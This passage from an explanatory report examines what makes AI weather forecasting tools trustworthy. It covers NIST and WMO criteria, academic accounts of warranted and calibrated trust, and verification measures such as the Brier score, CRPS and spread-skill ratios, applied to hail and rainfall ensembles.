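| No separate item | Human agency and oversight | See whether a forecaster can overrule it |
| No separate item | Societal and environmental well-being | Measure the electricity it uses |

Accuracy is the easiest of these to measure, and NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness. NIST recommends testing on cases that represent the conditions of expected use. For a hail tool, that would mean including ranchland as well as towns. A service can then use the same data to measure part of fairness, by checking whether the tool is equally accurate in both.

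NIST uses a definition of "reliable" under which an item performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Meteorologists also use "reliability" for the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. A hail forecasting tool that ran every night for a year without a fault could meet the definition NIST uses, but it would be unreliable in the meteorological sense if hail fell on only 10 per cent of the days when it forecast a 30 per cent chance.

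Privacy hardly applies to a model that works on wind, pressure and moisture. Safety does apply, but it is hard to attribute to the tool alone, because a bad hail forecast endangers people only through what a forecaster does with it. Accountability and oversight depend on an office and its rules, so a service can assess them, but not by scoring forecasts.

Neither list has a pass mark. NIST, which calls trustworthiness "a social concept", leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement and accepts that all seven characteristics rarely apply in one setting. It also says that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, so somebody has to decide which characteristics matter before looking for the weakest. Otherwise a hail tool would count as untrustworthy merely because it had no privacy protection.

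The American list is also under revision. According to notices added later to the web version of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces a separate profile for operators of critical infrastructure, which was at the concept note stage in April 2026. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for organizations to design their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This approach is probably more useful for weather services, since the general lists cover only some of their needs.

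### What the weather organizations ask for

At an extraordinary congress in October 2025, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water, called for ethical frameworks on the responsible use of AI (*World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings*, 2025). The congress also recognized that AI systems still have considerable difficulty with local high-impact weather, which includes hail, and wanted solutions tested and demonstrated for operational use.

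WMO's *Artificial intelligence* calls verification, the systematic comparison of forecasts with what happened, essential before operational use. WMO's expert bodies are developing ways to compare AI, physics-based and hybrid systems on forecast skill, physical consistency, robustness, and performance across regions and events. Neither general list has a separate heading for physical consistency. WMO's *Forecasting the Future* explains that it matters for AI models because they rely on training data rather than physical equations. The early version of AIFS that forecast negative rainfall was physically inconsistent, a fault that checks on privacy or accountability would not have found.

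WMO also allows for users' judgements. In a pilot project in Malawi, forecasters run MET Norway's Bris model, compare its output with their existing forecasts, and assess how useful it is for early warnings.

NOAA's National Weather Service has applied some of the same principles to software that translates its warnings and forecasts. Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2025) name transparency, fairness and human oversight as guides for the design in *From Binary to Bilingual*. Fairness depended on the choice of individual words. Forecasters in Puerto Rico had long used *tronada* for a thunderstorm, but Cuban and Mexican colleagues did not recognize it, so the national Spanish model uses *tormenta* or *tormenta eléctrica*. For oversight, the pilot gave bilingual forecasters an hour to correct each translation before the system sent it out.

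The pilot also measured performance as the agreement between the software's suggested words and the forecasters' final text. Agreement was about 65 per cent before training on weather bulletins and 99 per cent by 2023 for two hurricane products. Yet one aim of the programme is full automation for offices with no bilingual staff. The principle of oversight is hardest to satisfy in those offices, which need the tool most, because nobody there can check its output.

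### Contracts and warranted trust

A list of criteria does not specify what a particular model is supposed to do. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) address this in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* with the idea of a contract, which they take from philosophers such as Hawley. A contract specifies the behaviour that a user expects from a model in a given context. It may be unwritten, but Jacovi and colleagues insist that anyone who discusses trust in the model should make it explicit. A model is trustworthy *to a contract* if it can keep that contract. A contract can come from any of the European requirements or from a forecaster's needs, such as hail probabilities that match how often hail occurs.

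A person trusts the model to keep a contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. If she sees no risk, there is no trust. Jacovi and colleagues reserve the word "trust" for systems to which users attribute something like intent, and would call dependence on other systems "reliance". Many forecasters presumably see a random forest as a calculation, but contracts are just as useful for describing what they expect of it.

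Jacovi and colleagues conclude from a similar example to the one below that trust in a model's correctness depends more on knowing when it is right and when it is wrong than on its overall score. Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no hail forecast on 100 days, half with isolated supercells and half with lines of storms. It is right on 45 of the supercell days and 5 of the others, so its accuracy is 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin. A forecaster who knows this pattern can still use the tool with some confidence on supercell days, and could even predict the opposite of its forecast on the rest.

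They call trust *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a well-funded team produces both a good model and an attractive display. A forecaster who trusts the model because of the display would trust it just as much if its forecasts got worse, so her trust is unwarranted. Her trust would fall if it were based on the forecasts. This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change shows how much of the trust was warranted.

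The experiment would be difficult to run with hail forecasts. Researchers should not secretly degrade a tool on a live warning desk, so they would have to use past cases. They would also need enough cases with severe storms. In a month without any, a forecaster who judges the tool strictly by its results would see almost no evidence that it had got worse, so her unchanged trust would prove little.

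*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate, meaning at the right level, without being warranted. The forecaster who trusts a model because they like its display has appropriate but unwarranted trust as long as the model is good. If an upgrade makes the forecasts worse but leaves the display unchanged, that trust will be too high.

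Warranted trust in a neural network mostly has to come from its behaviour, as judged by an expert, recorded in service, or measured on test cases. Jacovi and colleagues say this amounts to trusting the evaluation. The data must be accurate and representative, conditions must not have changed much since the evaluation, and the score must measure the behaviour specified in the contract.

### Trustworthiness as a user's judgement

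In *(Re)Conceptualizing trustworthy AI*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025) review research on trust between people, trust in automation, and risk, and argue that nobody can build trustworthiness entirely into an AI system. They describe trustworthiness as perceptual in practice, because the user making a decision assesses whether, when and to what extent a model's output is trustworthy, even if the developers followed every standard. It is also context-dependent, they argue, because this assessment can change with time pressure or the stakes of the decision.

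The Kansas forecaster might accept the hail tool's figure on a quiet afternoon but ignore the tool and look at the radar when a storm is an hour from a crowded fairground, even though the tool has not changed.

Amy McGovern, a co-author who directs the US research institute behind much of this work, gives the group's definitions in her slides, *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*. She defines trust as the degree to which someone relies on, or puts faith in, someone or something under uncertainty. She defines trustworthiness as "an assessment of whether, why, or to what degree" someone or something should be trusted. She presents these as one set of definitions among many.

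The definition of trust combines an attitude with an action, and the two do not always match. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite many cases in which people say they trust an AI system but do not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which participants reported trusting AI less than human advisers on moral questions, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

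Their review also distinguishes *actual* trustworthiness, whether a system has the characteristics that make it worthy of trust, from *perceived* trustworthiness, whether people think it has them. Engineers can make a system safe and accurate, but they can't control how people perceive it. Wirz and colleagues would presumably agree with that last point, since it is much of their argument against treating trustworthiness as something a developer can complete before release.

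### Calibrated trust and the objections to it

John Lee and Katrina See connected the two definitions in 2004 with an account of how well a person's trust fits a system, which engineers and psychologists have since used widely. Lee also co-wrote the paper by Bostrom and colleagues. In Lee and See's account, trust is calibrated to the extent that it matches the system's trustworthiness. Too much trust leads to misuse, such as following a tool when it is unsafe to do so, and too little leads to disuse. Calibration means something different for a probability forecast, where it is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

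Lee and See add two more terms. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between better and worse systems. Suppose three hail tools are useful on 80, 60 and 40 per cent of days, and a forecaster expects each to be useful on 60 per cent. Her average is right, but her trust has no resolution, so she trusts the best tool too little and the worst too much. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular situation. A forecaster who gives the tool from the earlier example a single rating of 50 per cent has unspecific trust. With more specific trust, she would expect it to be right on nine in ten supercell days and one in ten days with lines of storms.

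Bostrom and colleagues report several objections to calibration as a goal, including that trust is partly emotional. People interpret information through their feelings, and feelings about one part of a system can spread to another. A forecaster whose office missed a deadly hailstorm with one AI tool may distrust an unrelated one that predicts fog. This explains why trust often doesn't match performance, but it doesn't show that the mismatch is harmless, since people affected by fog would be better served if she checked the fog tool's own record.

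Trust also changes with every use. The limited research on AI built into other systems suggests that errors reduce trust sharply and that trust recovers slowly. A single measurement can therefore go out of date within days. The model may change too, as AIFS did. Researchers would have to track both trust and the model, which is expensive but possible in principle.

The most serious difficulty is that no single standard fits every context. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with exposure limits in medicine, where a dose that is safe for adults may harm a child. A contract can specify its context, but each added condition leaves fewer cases to test it on. If a service has 120 past cases of severe hail and divides them among ten counties, three types of storm and two forecast ranges, it has on average two cases for each combination. A standard precise enough for a given decision may therefore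 be impossible to test. Whichever definition they prefer, forecasters have to use judgement for decisions where the testable standards are too crude.

Some of the disagreement may never go away. *The epistemologies of trust*, a paper based on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, attributes the lack of an agreed definition to different worldviews. Some people treat trust as something to measure, while others see it as a relationship or ask who holds power over whom. More data on hail tools would not settle these differences, but it would show whether a particular forecaster expects too much of a tool.

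### Good and poor models, trusted and distrusted

The two definitions are easiest to compare using specific cases, such as one in which a "good" model meets a contract to give useful warning of severe hail a day ahead.

When a forecaster trusts a good model, the model satisfies both definitions, because it meets the published standard and she judges it trustworthy. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) sets out the possible combinations in a two-by-two table and labels this one "warranted trust". Under the causal definition this label is too broad, because the table does not show why she trusts the model, and her only reason may be that she likes the display.

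A good model that forecasters distrust is a harder case for the standards view. On that view the model is trustworthy, and there is little to add except perhaps that its users need training. A 2019 US government research plan called for operators to take time for adequate training, but Bostrom and colleagues object that this moves part of the burden from designers to users. Forecasters also have little time for training during a severe-weather shift. On the perceptual view, a forecaster may distrust the model because she is under pressure, knows other guidance better, or remembers one bad miss. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* adds that a person's expertise and personality also affect trust, so not everyone will trust even the most trustworthy model.

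Poor documentation is one reason a good model might go unused, and the published standards cover it, since both official lists include transparency. Sometimes, though, the user has noticed something that the standard left out. For example, she is right to ignore a forecast that arrives after her deadline, however accurate it is.

In a spring 2024 NOAA experiment described by McGovern, participants rated week-ahead forecasts from three AI models and the GFS, NOAA's physics-based global model. They rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, the best-rated AI model, on four. The participants favoured the GFS more often than objective scores did, and McGovern thinks they probably liked its more realistic detail. It is hard to say whether they were right. If the forecasts were meant to keep errors small, the participants undervalued the AI models. If the forecasts were meant to show what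 kind of storms to expect, the detail could have been useful. But realistic-looking detail in a week-ahead forecast can be in the wrong place, in which case their preference was a mistake.

The perceptual view has difficulty with poor models that forecasters trust. If trustworthiness were whatever the user perceives, a forecaster who believed in a useless hail tool could not be wrong to call it trustworthy, and the family camping in the county would suffer the consequences. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust, and a medical case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

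Wirz and colleagues can avoid this result because their definition refers to an assessment of whether something *should* be trusted, and an assessment can be mistaken. But the forecaster's assessment can be mistaken only if there is some fact about the tool for it to get wrong. The obvious candidate is the tool's record against a stated contract. The perceptual view therefore works best as an account of perceived trustworthiness, with actual trustworthiness treated separately. This reading is compatible with standards and gives up only the claim that trustworthiness is nothing more than perception, a claim Wirz and colleagues may not intend to make.

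Forecasters who distrust a poor model are right to do so, but their reason may be wrong. Those who reject it because of its record will reconsider when a better version arrives, while those who reject it because it is AI will reject the better version too. Both groups could easily receive the same score in a survey taken before the upgrade.

### What remains to be studied

Bostrom and colleagues describe reconciling calibration with subjective trust as "a work in progress". In their research agenda, they call for studies of how developers and users can work together without exhausting either group, better measurement of trust as it changes, closer scrutiny of standards and calibration, and tests of whether findings on communicating risk also hold for the uncertainties of AI models. They recommend following professionals over time as a particular model is developed and used, because a single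 questionnaire cannot show how trust and a forecaster's memory of past performance affect each other.

Developing tools with forecasters has its own limits. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish "deep divers", who know some AI and enjoy discussing the model, from "surface skimmers", who only want to use it. Developers can easily recruit deep divers, but they expect most future users to be skimmers. A hail tool designed with the help of three deep divers might suit them well but confuse other forecasters.

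They also warn against making increased trust the goal, and propose investigating gaps between users' trust and a published standard. If forecasters distrust a tool that meets the standard, researchers can ask whether the forecasters misjudge the tool or the standard omits something they need. The remedy depends on the answer. Forecasters who underrate a tool's skill need to see its record, while those who get its output too late need a faster tool.

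## Measuring the quality of a forecast

A forecaster deciding whether to trust a hail tool can start with its record, but a record can be good in more than one way. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished consistency, quality and value. Consistency is how closely a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is how closely forecasts match what happened. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that people get from using the forecasts to make decisions.

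Consistency applies most naturally to people. Suppose the Kansas forecaster believes the chance of hail is 30 per cent but publishes 10 per cent because last week's false alarm embarrassed her. Her forecast is inconsistent whatever the weather does. Brooks and Doswell (1996) observe that forecasters have complete control over this kind of goodness, but other people can hardly check it. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty is "an extreme form of inconsistency". Few forecasters are certain about hail a day ahead, so a flat "no hail" rarely matches what they believe. A random forest has no private judgement that its output could misreport. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Weather Bench*, a set of test cases for severe weather, also apply the word to models whose forecasts are consistent over time, which is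 a different useful property.

A forecast can have quality without value, or the reverse. *Forecast verification*, an online guide maintained by a World Meteorological Organization working group (JWGFVR), gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right and hardly ever useful. It also describes a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. That forecast would do poorly on most standard scores, but a forecaster could use it to tell the public that scattered storms are likely. Murphy adds that value does not rise linearly with quality, and may even fall as a score improves if the score measures only one aspect of quality.

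### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a model gives severe hail a 10 per cent chance on 80 days and a 60 per cent chance on 20 days. Hail falls on 8 of the 80 days and on 8 of the 20. If an office warns on every 60 per cent day and on no others, its 100 days look like this:

| | Hail | No hail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 hits | 12 false alarms | 20 |
| No warning | 8 misses | 72 correct negatives | 80 |
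| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The *hit rate* is the share of hail days that had a warning. The *false alarm ratio* is the share of warning days that had no hail. The *critical success index* (CSI) is the share of days with a warning or hail that had both.

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}} = \frac{8}{16} = 0.50$$

$$\text{false alarm ratio} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}} = \frac{12}{20} = 0.60$$

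$$\text{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}} = \frac{8}{28} \approx 0.29$$

The office was right on 80 per cent of days, but an office that never warned at all would have been right on 84 per cent. The CSI avoids this problem by leaving out the 72 days with no warning and no hail.

If an office warned every day, its hit rate would be 1, but its false alarm ratio would be 0.84 and its CSI would fall to 0.16. The hit rate therefore means little without the false alarm ratio. However, the CSI counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and it tends to be lower for rarer events, so a low CSI in a county with little hail may be due more to the rarity of hail than to a poor model.

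The same table also gives the *frequency bias*, the number of warnings divided by the number of hail days. Here it is 20/16, or 1.25, so the office warns somewhat too often. Moldovan and colleagues found that the pre-operational AIFS had a frequency bias well below 1 for rainfall of more than 10 mm.

All these numbers change if the office chooses another threshold for warning. The *relative operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false alarm *rate* at every threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of hail-free days that had a warning, here 12 out of 84, and is easy to confuse with the false alarm ratio. The area under the curve is 1 for a model that separates hail days perfectly from other days and 0.5 for one that cannot separate them at all. For the hail model it is 0.68. It would still be 0.68 if the model gave 95 per cent instead of 60 on those 20 days,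 because the days would keep the same order. A forecaster who took the 95 per cent literally would be badly misled, and she could not detect the error from the ROC curve.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score judges the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if hail fell and 0 if it did not:

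$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect score is 0. The penalty for a 60 per cent forecast is $0.4^2 = 0.16$ if hail falls and $0.6^2 = 0.36$ if it does not. Over the 100 days, the penalties add up to 12.8, so the Brier score is 0.128.

That number is hard to interpret alone, because rare events make a good Brier score easy to get. If hail fell on one day in 100, a model that always gave it no chance would score 0.01. Meteorologists therefore compare the score with that of a simple reference, usually the base rate. In the example hail fell on 16 per cent of days, and a forecast of 16 per cent every day would score 0.1344. The model's skill is the proportion by which it improves on this:

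$$1 - \frac{0.128}{0.1344} \approx 0.05$$

An improvement of 5 per cent is not much. In 1973 Murphy showed how to find out why a score is poor, by splitting it into three terms. If the model uses only a few distinct probabilities $p_k$, each on $n_k$ days, and hail follows with frequency $\bar{o}_k$, then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

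where $\bar{o}$ is the base rate. The calibration term, which meteorologists call the reliability term, is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. The 10 per cent forecasts add nothing to it, since hail followed 10 per cent of them. Hail followed only 40 per cent of the 60 per cent forecasts, so the term is $0.2 \times (0.6-0.4)^2 = 0.008$.

Resolution measures how well the model separates days into groups with different frequencies of hail. It is $0.8 \times (0.10-0.16)^2 + 0.2 \times (0.40-0.16)^2 = 0.0144$, and it is subtracted from the score, where lower is better. Uncertainty is $0.16 \times 0.84 = 0.1344$. It depends only on how often it hails, so no model can change it. The score is therefore $0.008 - 0.0144 + 0.1344 = 0.128$.

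So the 60 per cent forecasts are overconfident, but the model still has skill, because hail was four times as frequent on those days as on the others. The developers could easily correct the overconfidence by relabelling every 60 per cent forecast as 40 per cent. The calibration term would then fall to zero, the score would improve to 0.12 and the skill would more than double, to about 11 per cent. Relabelling cannot add resolution, however. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) points out that a perfectly calibrated model can still have a resolution of zero if it does not distinguish between situations. A forecast of 16 per cent every day is an example.

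Two models can have the same Brier score for opposite reasons. Suppose a second model gives 8 per cent on 50 days, of which 4 have hail, and 24 per cent on the other 50, of which 12 have hail. It is perfectly calibrated, but its resolution is only 0.0064, so its score is also 0.128. A forecaster can take its figures at face value, but no day stands out. The first model's figures are exaggerated, but it picks out 20 days that include half the days with hail. A forecaster who knows about the exaggeration would probably prefer the first model.

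### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots how often the event happened against the forecast probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal when the forecast probabilities were too high and above it when they were too low. The first hail model has one point on the diagonal, at 10 per cent, and one below it, because the event happened only 40 per cent of the time when the forecast was 60 per cent. A flat line means that the model has no resolution. Good diagrams also show how many forecasts each point is based on.

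Twenty days are not much evidence. If the true chance of hail was 60 per cent on each day with a 60 per cent forecast, and the days were independent, luck alone would produce 8 or fewer hail days about 6 per cent of the time. The JWGFVR guide recommends putting error bars on verification results, especially for rare events.

Having too few ensemble members can also make an otherwise faultless model look overconfident on a reliability diagram. Suppose the true chance of rain is 40 per cent every day and such a model runs 10 members. On some days 6 of the 10 will happen to produce rain, giving a forecast of 60 per cent, but rain will follow only 40 per cent of those forecasts. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) found this effect in ECMWF forecasts for several weeks ahead. The curves in their diagrams were flat enough to suggest serious faults, but sampling noise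 alone would have made them about as flat.

### Why honest probabilities score best

The Brier score also encourages consistency in Murphy's sense. If a forecaster believes that the chance of hail is $q$ and publishes $p$, she should expect a penalty of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

She cannot affect the last term, and the first is zero only if she publishes what she believes. If she believes the probability is 30 per cent and publishes that, her expected penalty is 0.21. If she publishes 10 or 50 per cent instead, it is 0.25. Statisticians call a score *proper* if no other forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

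A score can look reasonable and still fail this test. Suppose the office replaced the squared difference between probability and outcome with the absolute difference. A forecaster who believed the chance of hail was 30 per cent would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for publishing 30 per cent and 0.30 for publishing zero. Forecasters would get the lowest expected penalty by publishing zero whenever they believed the chance of hail was below one half.

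The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of zero probability for hail receives an infinite penalty if hail falls. The Brier penalty would be at most 1. The two scores can therefore rank models differently, and an office worried about forecasts that rule out events too confidently has some reason to look at both.

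A proper score rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to make a good forecast. A forecaster who knows nothing specific about tomorrow does best by reporting the base rate, and her score will be no better than the base rate's. For the same mathematical reason, training a neural network to minimize a proper score pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data. The probabilities may not reach those frequencies, however, and future events may not resemble the training data.

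### Scoring a whole ensemble

Forecasters often need to know how much rain will fall, and not only whether it will exceed one threshold. For ensembles, most developers report the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It is the Brier score for the event "at most $x$ millimetres", added up over every possible $x$:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

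Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of at most $x$, $y$ is the amount that fell, and the bold 1 stands for 1 when $y$ is at most $x$ and for 0 otherwise. The result is in the units of the forecast, such as millimetres, and lower is better. *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles* (2026) gives a form that is easier to compute from the members:

$$\text{CRPS} = \text{members' average error} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average difference between two members})$$

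The example of the two neighbouring towns, one of which will get 20 mm of rain, shows the effect of the second term. A single forecast of 10 mm for each town is wrong by 10 mm, so its CRPS is 10. A single forecast of 20 mm for one town and none for the other is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 mm the other half, so its CRPS also averages 10. In a large ensemble, half the members could forecast the rain for one town and half for the other. For either town, the members would then be wrong by 10 mm on average, and two members picked at random would differ by 10 mm on average. The CRPS would be $10 - 5 = 5$, half that of either single forecast. Spread that did not reflect real uncertainty would not lower the CRPS on average, because it would add more error than the second term subtracts.

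### Storms in the wrong place

Many comparisons of AI models still score single forecasts by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, which makes sense if those errors do the most harm. But it also favours blurred forecasts, both in training and when researchers compare finished models.

Squared error also penalizes a misplaced storm twice. If 20 mm of rain falls on one town and the model forecasts it for the next town instead, the squared errors are 400 for the first town and 400 for the second. A model that forecast no rain anywhere would have a total of only 400. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. It gives the better score to the forecast with no storm, although most forecasters would much rather have the one that put the storm in the next town.

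Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show with a short calculation why smoothing pays. Rescale the weather so that it varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a forecast has standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the truth, its expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho$$

which is smallest when $\sigma = \rho$. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast that varies as much as real weather has an expected error of 0.80. Shrinking all its ups and downs to 60 per cent of their size cuts the error to 0.64, a gain of 20 per cent from no extra knowledge of the weather.

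The effect is strongest for small features, because they are the hardest to predict and a small displacement moves them clear of their true position. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that squared error penalizes a 50 km displacement 1,600 times as heavily for a cluster of thunderstorms as for one of the planet-sized waves that steer the weather. This estimate uses an approximation for small displacements, and the paper's full formula gives a ratio nearer 1,300. Either ratio is large enough to explain why training on squared error removes storms from forecasts but preserves the large waves.

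Human forecasters do something similar when they hedge. The meteorologist Laurie Wilson describes hedging on a weather map as a tendency to understate the strength of weather systems or to place features such as fronts less precisely. Forecasters do this to avoid a bad score, whereas a neural network does it because its training selected for it, but in both cases the reader gets a map that may understate the weather or place it imprecisely.

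Subich and colleagues replaced the squared error with a penalty that treats the strength and position of features separately, so a model can no longer reduce its penalty for misplacing a storm by weakening it. After about 26 days' worth of further training on one graphics processor, the finest detail GraphCast could represent improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds also improved. By the formula above, sharper forecasts tend to have a worse RMSE unless they are also better correlated with the weather. A service that chose between models on RMSE alone could therefore easily pick the one that is less useful in a storm.

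Verification can also allow for near misses. The *fractions skill score* compares the share of grid cells with a given condition, such as heavy rain, inside a window on the forecast map with the share inside the same window on the observed map. A forecast that puts a storm 20 km out of place scores badly with small windows and well with large ones. Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, used this score to compare HRRRCast, an experimental AI model with a 3 km grid, with the HRRR, NOAA's physics-based model. They had trained HRRRCast on the HRRR's analyses. For intense storms, single forecasts from the two models scored about the same with a 6 km window, but HRRRCast scored clearly better with windows of 30 and 90 km.

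They also measured the storms as objects. HRRRCast generally put storms closer to the right place than the HRRR did, but it broke them into too many small pieces, while the HRRR merged them into too few large ones. Location matters most to a forecaster deciding which counties to watch, but telling a line of storms from separate supercells also requires accurate shapes, which neither model reliably produces.

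### How well calibrated current AI ensembles are

An ensemble can have a low CRPS and still be poorly calibrated, because small errors can make up for members that are too alike. Developers also report the *spread-skill ratio*, which divides the spread of the members by the error of their average. In a calibrated ensemble the ratio is about 1. A ratio below 1 means the members are too alike and the ensemble is overconfident, while a ratio above 1 means they differ too much.

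By this measure, the best global AI ensembles are well calibrated on average. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports ratios close to 1 at all forecast ranges for Google DeepMind's FGN. FGN also had a better CRPS than its predecessor, GenCast, on 99.9 per cent of the combinations of variable, level and range tested, with an average improvement of 6.5 per cent. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports ratios near 1 for its model, though the ensemble members were somewhat too similar from about one to eight days ahead.

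Evaluations of GenCast's calibration differ. The FourCastNet 3 paper found GenCast's ensemble members mostly too varied, while the FGN paper found its calibration good but slightly weaker than FGN's for the first five to seven days. *U-Cast* (2026) ranked GenCast second for spread, behind ArchesWeatherGen, among the existing models tested for comparison. These findings can all be true, since an ensemble can be a little too varied and still be better calibrated than most.

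Ensemble forecasts can be poorly calibrated at the start. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) tested an ensemble that uses AI for both the analysis (the estimate of current weather) and the forecast. In the analysis, the ratio was only 0.43 to 0.68 for the six variables tested, so the ensemble greatly understated the uncertainty. By the first day the ratio was between 0.91 and 1.10, and over ten days it averaged about 0.96 for every variable except near-surface temperature, where it averaged 0.92.

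That paper also used *rank histograms*, which count how often the observed value falls in each position among the ranked ensemble members, from below the lowest to above the highest. A calibrated ensemble gives a flat histogram. An ensemble with too little spread gives a U shape because the observed value often falls outside the members' range. A flat histogram would have 4 per cent of cases in each position, and the two outermost positions each held 3.1 to 5.5 per cent on the first day, which is close to flat.

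Such results depend on the data used as the truth. The same comparison scored forecasts against ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. The physics-based IFS ensemble had a ratio of 1.97 for near-surface temperature a day ahead, which appears to show far too much spread. But the ratios changed when ECMWF's operational analysis replaced ERA5, most of all at short range. Most global AI models were trained on ERA5, so scoring them against it probably makes them look slightly better than they are.

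The AIFS compares less favourably with the IFS when forecasts are checked against weather station measurements. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that the AIFS ensemble's CRPS was then about 4.6 per cent worse than the IFS ensemble's one day ahead and 3.7 per cent worse ten days ahead. Correcting both ensembles statistically for their past errors narrowed the gap. One day ahead, the corrected ensembles differed significantly at only a quarter of the stations, and the IFS was better at 71 per cent of those. In the tropics, the corrected AIFS was better at every forecast range, so forecast offices in Nairobi and Oslo could reasonably reach different conclusions about it.

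Heavy rain is harder still. Carpenter and colleagues compared forecasts of three-hour rainfall from HRRRCast's ensemble and the HREF, which combines several physics-based models, from late July to early October 2026. HRRRCast had the better CRPS and a 9 per cent lower RMSE, but its members' forecasts were far too similar, while those of the HREF's members differed too much. For light rain, the HREF was well calibrated, while HRRRCast's higher probabilities were overestimates.

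The order reversed for rainfall of more than 25.4 mm (one inch) in three hours. When the HREF gave its highest probabilities, that much rain fell only about 16 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for HRRRCast. This is an advantage for the AI model on the days that matter most for flood warnings, but forecasters still can't take either ensemble's high probabilities literally. The comparison also covers only two and a half months.

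Carpenter and colleagues then trained a second version of the model to minimize a form of the CRPS. Its spread was closer to correct for most variables, but still too small for rain and radar echoes, which matter most in thunderstorms. They still see reasons to keep the original design, because it preserves sharper storms. Better calibration may therefore reduce realistic detail, and a forecaster can't use a score alone to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

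### What the scores leave out

Every figure above is an average, and the JWGFVR guide warns that pooling cases tilts the result towards the most common conditions, such as days without severe weather. An ensemble with too little spread in storms and too much on calm days could still have a spread-skill ratio of 1. Splitting the record by season or type of storm would reveal this but leave fewer cases in each group. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) presents a global AI model that makes a new forecast every hour. It uses the Brier score for rain but leaves extreme rain for future work because such cases are too sparse to evaluate reliably.

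It can also be unclear which configuration of a model a score describes. HRRRCast's seven months of results cover three configurations, and the best one ran only for the last two months. Scoring all seven months understates the current model's skill, but the last two months include fewer storms.

Accuracy scores usually ignore whether a forecast arrives in time. Developers can correct this omission, but not others, such as accountability. WeatherNext 3's evaluation, for example, includes a test that starts from the time of the decision. A forecaster deciding at 16:00 about the weather at 18:00 can use only the forecasts already available, so the test accounts for their age.

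Guidance can improve a forecast's score without measurably raising the forecaster's confidence. In *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave only some participants in a NOAA forecasting experiment machine-learning probabilities of tornadoes, hail and damaging wind. Those participants issued outlooks that scored better on several measures for all three hazards, but their confidence in their outlooks did not differ significantly from the other group's.

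## Measuring what a forecast is worth to those who act on it

A forecast with a better score helps the public only if it leads to better decisions, which depends on what people can do about the weather and how much doing it costs. Meteorologists usually measure a forecast's value with the cost-loss model, in which a user decides each day whether to take the one protective action available.

### The cost-loss rule

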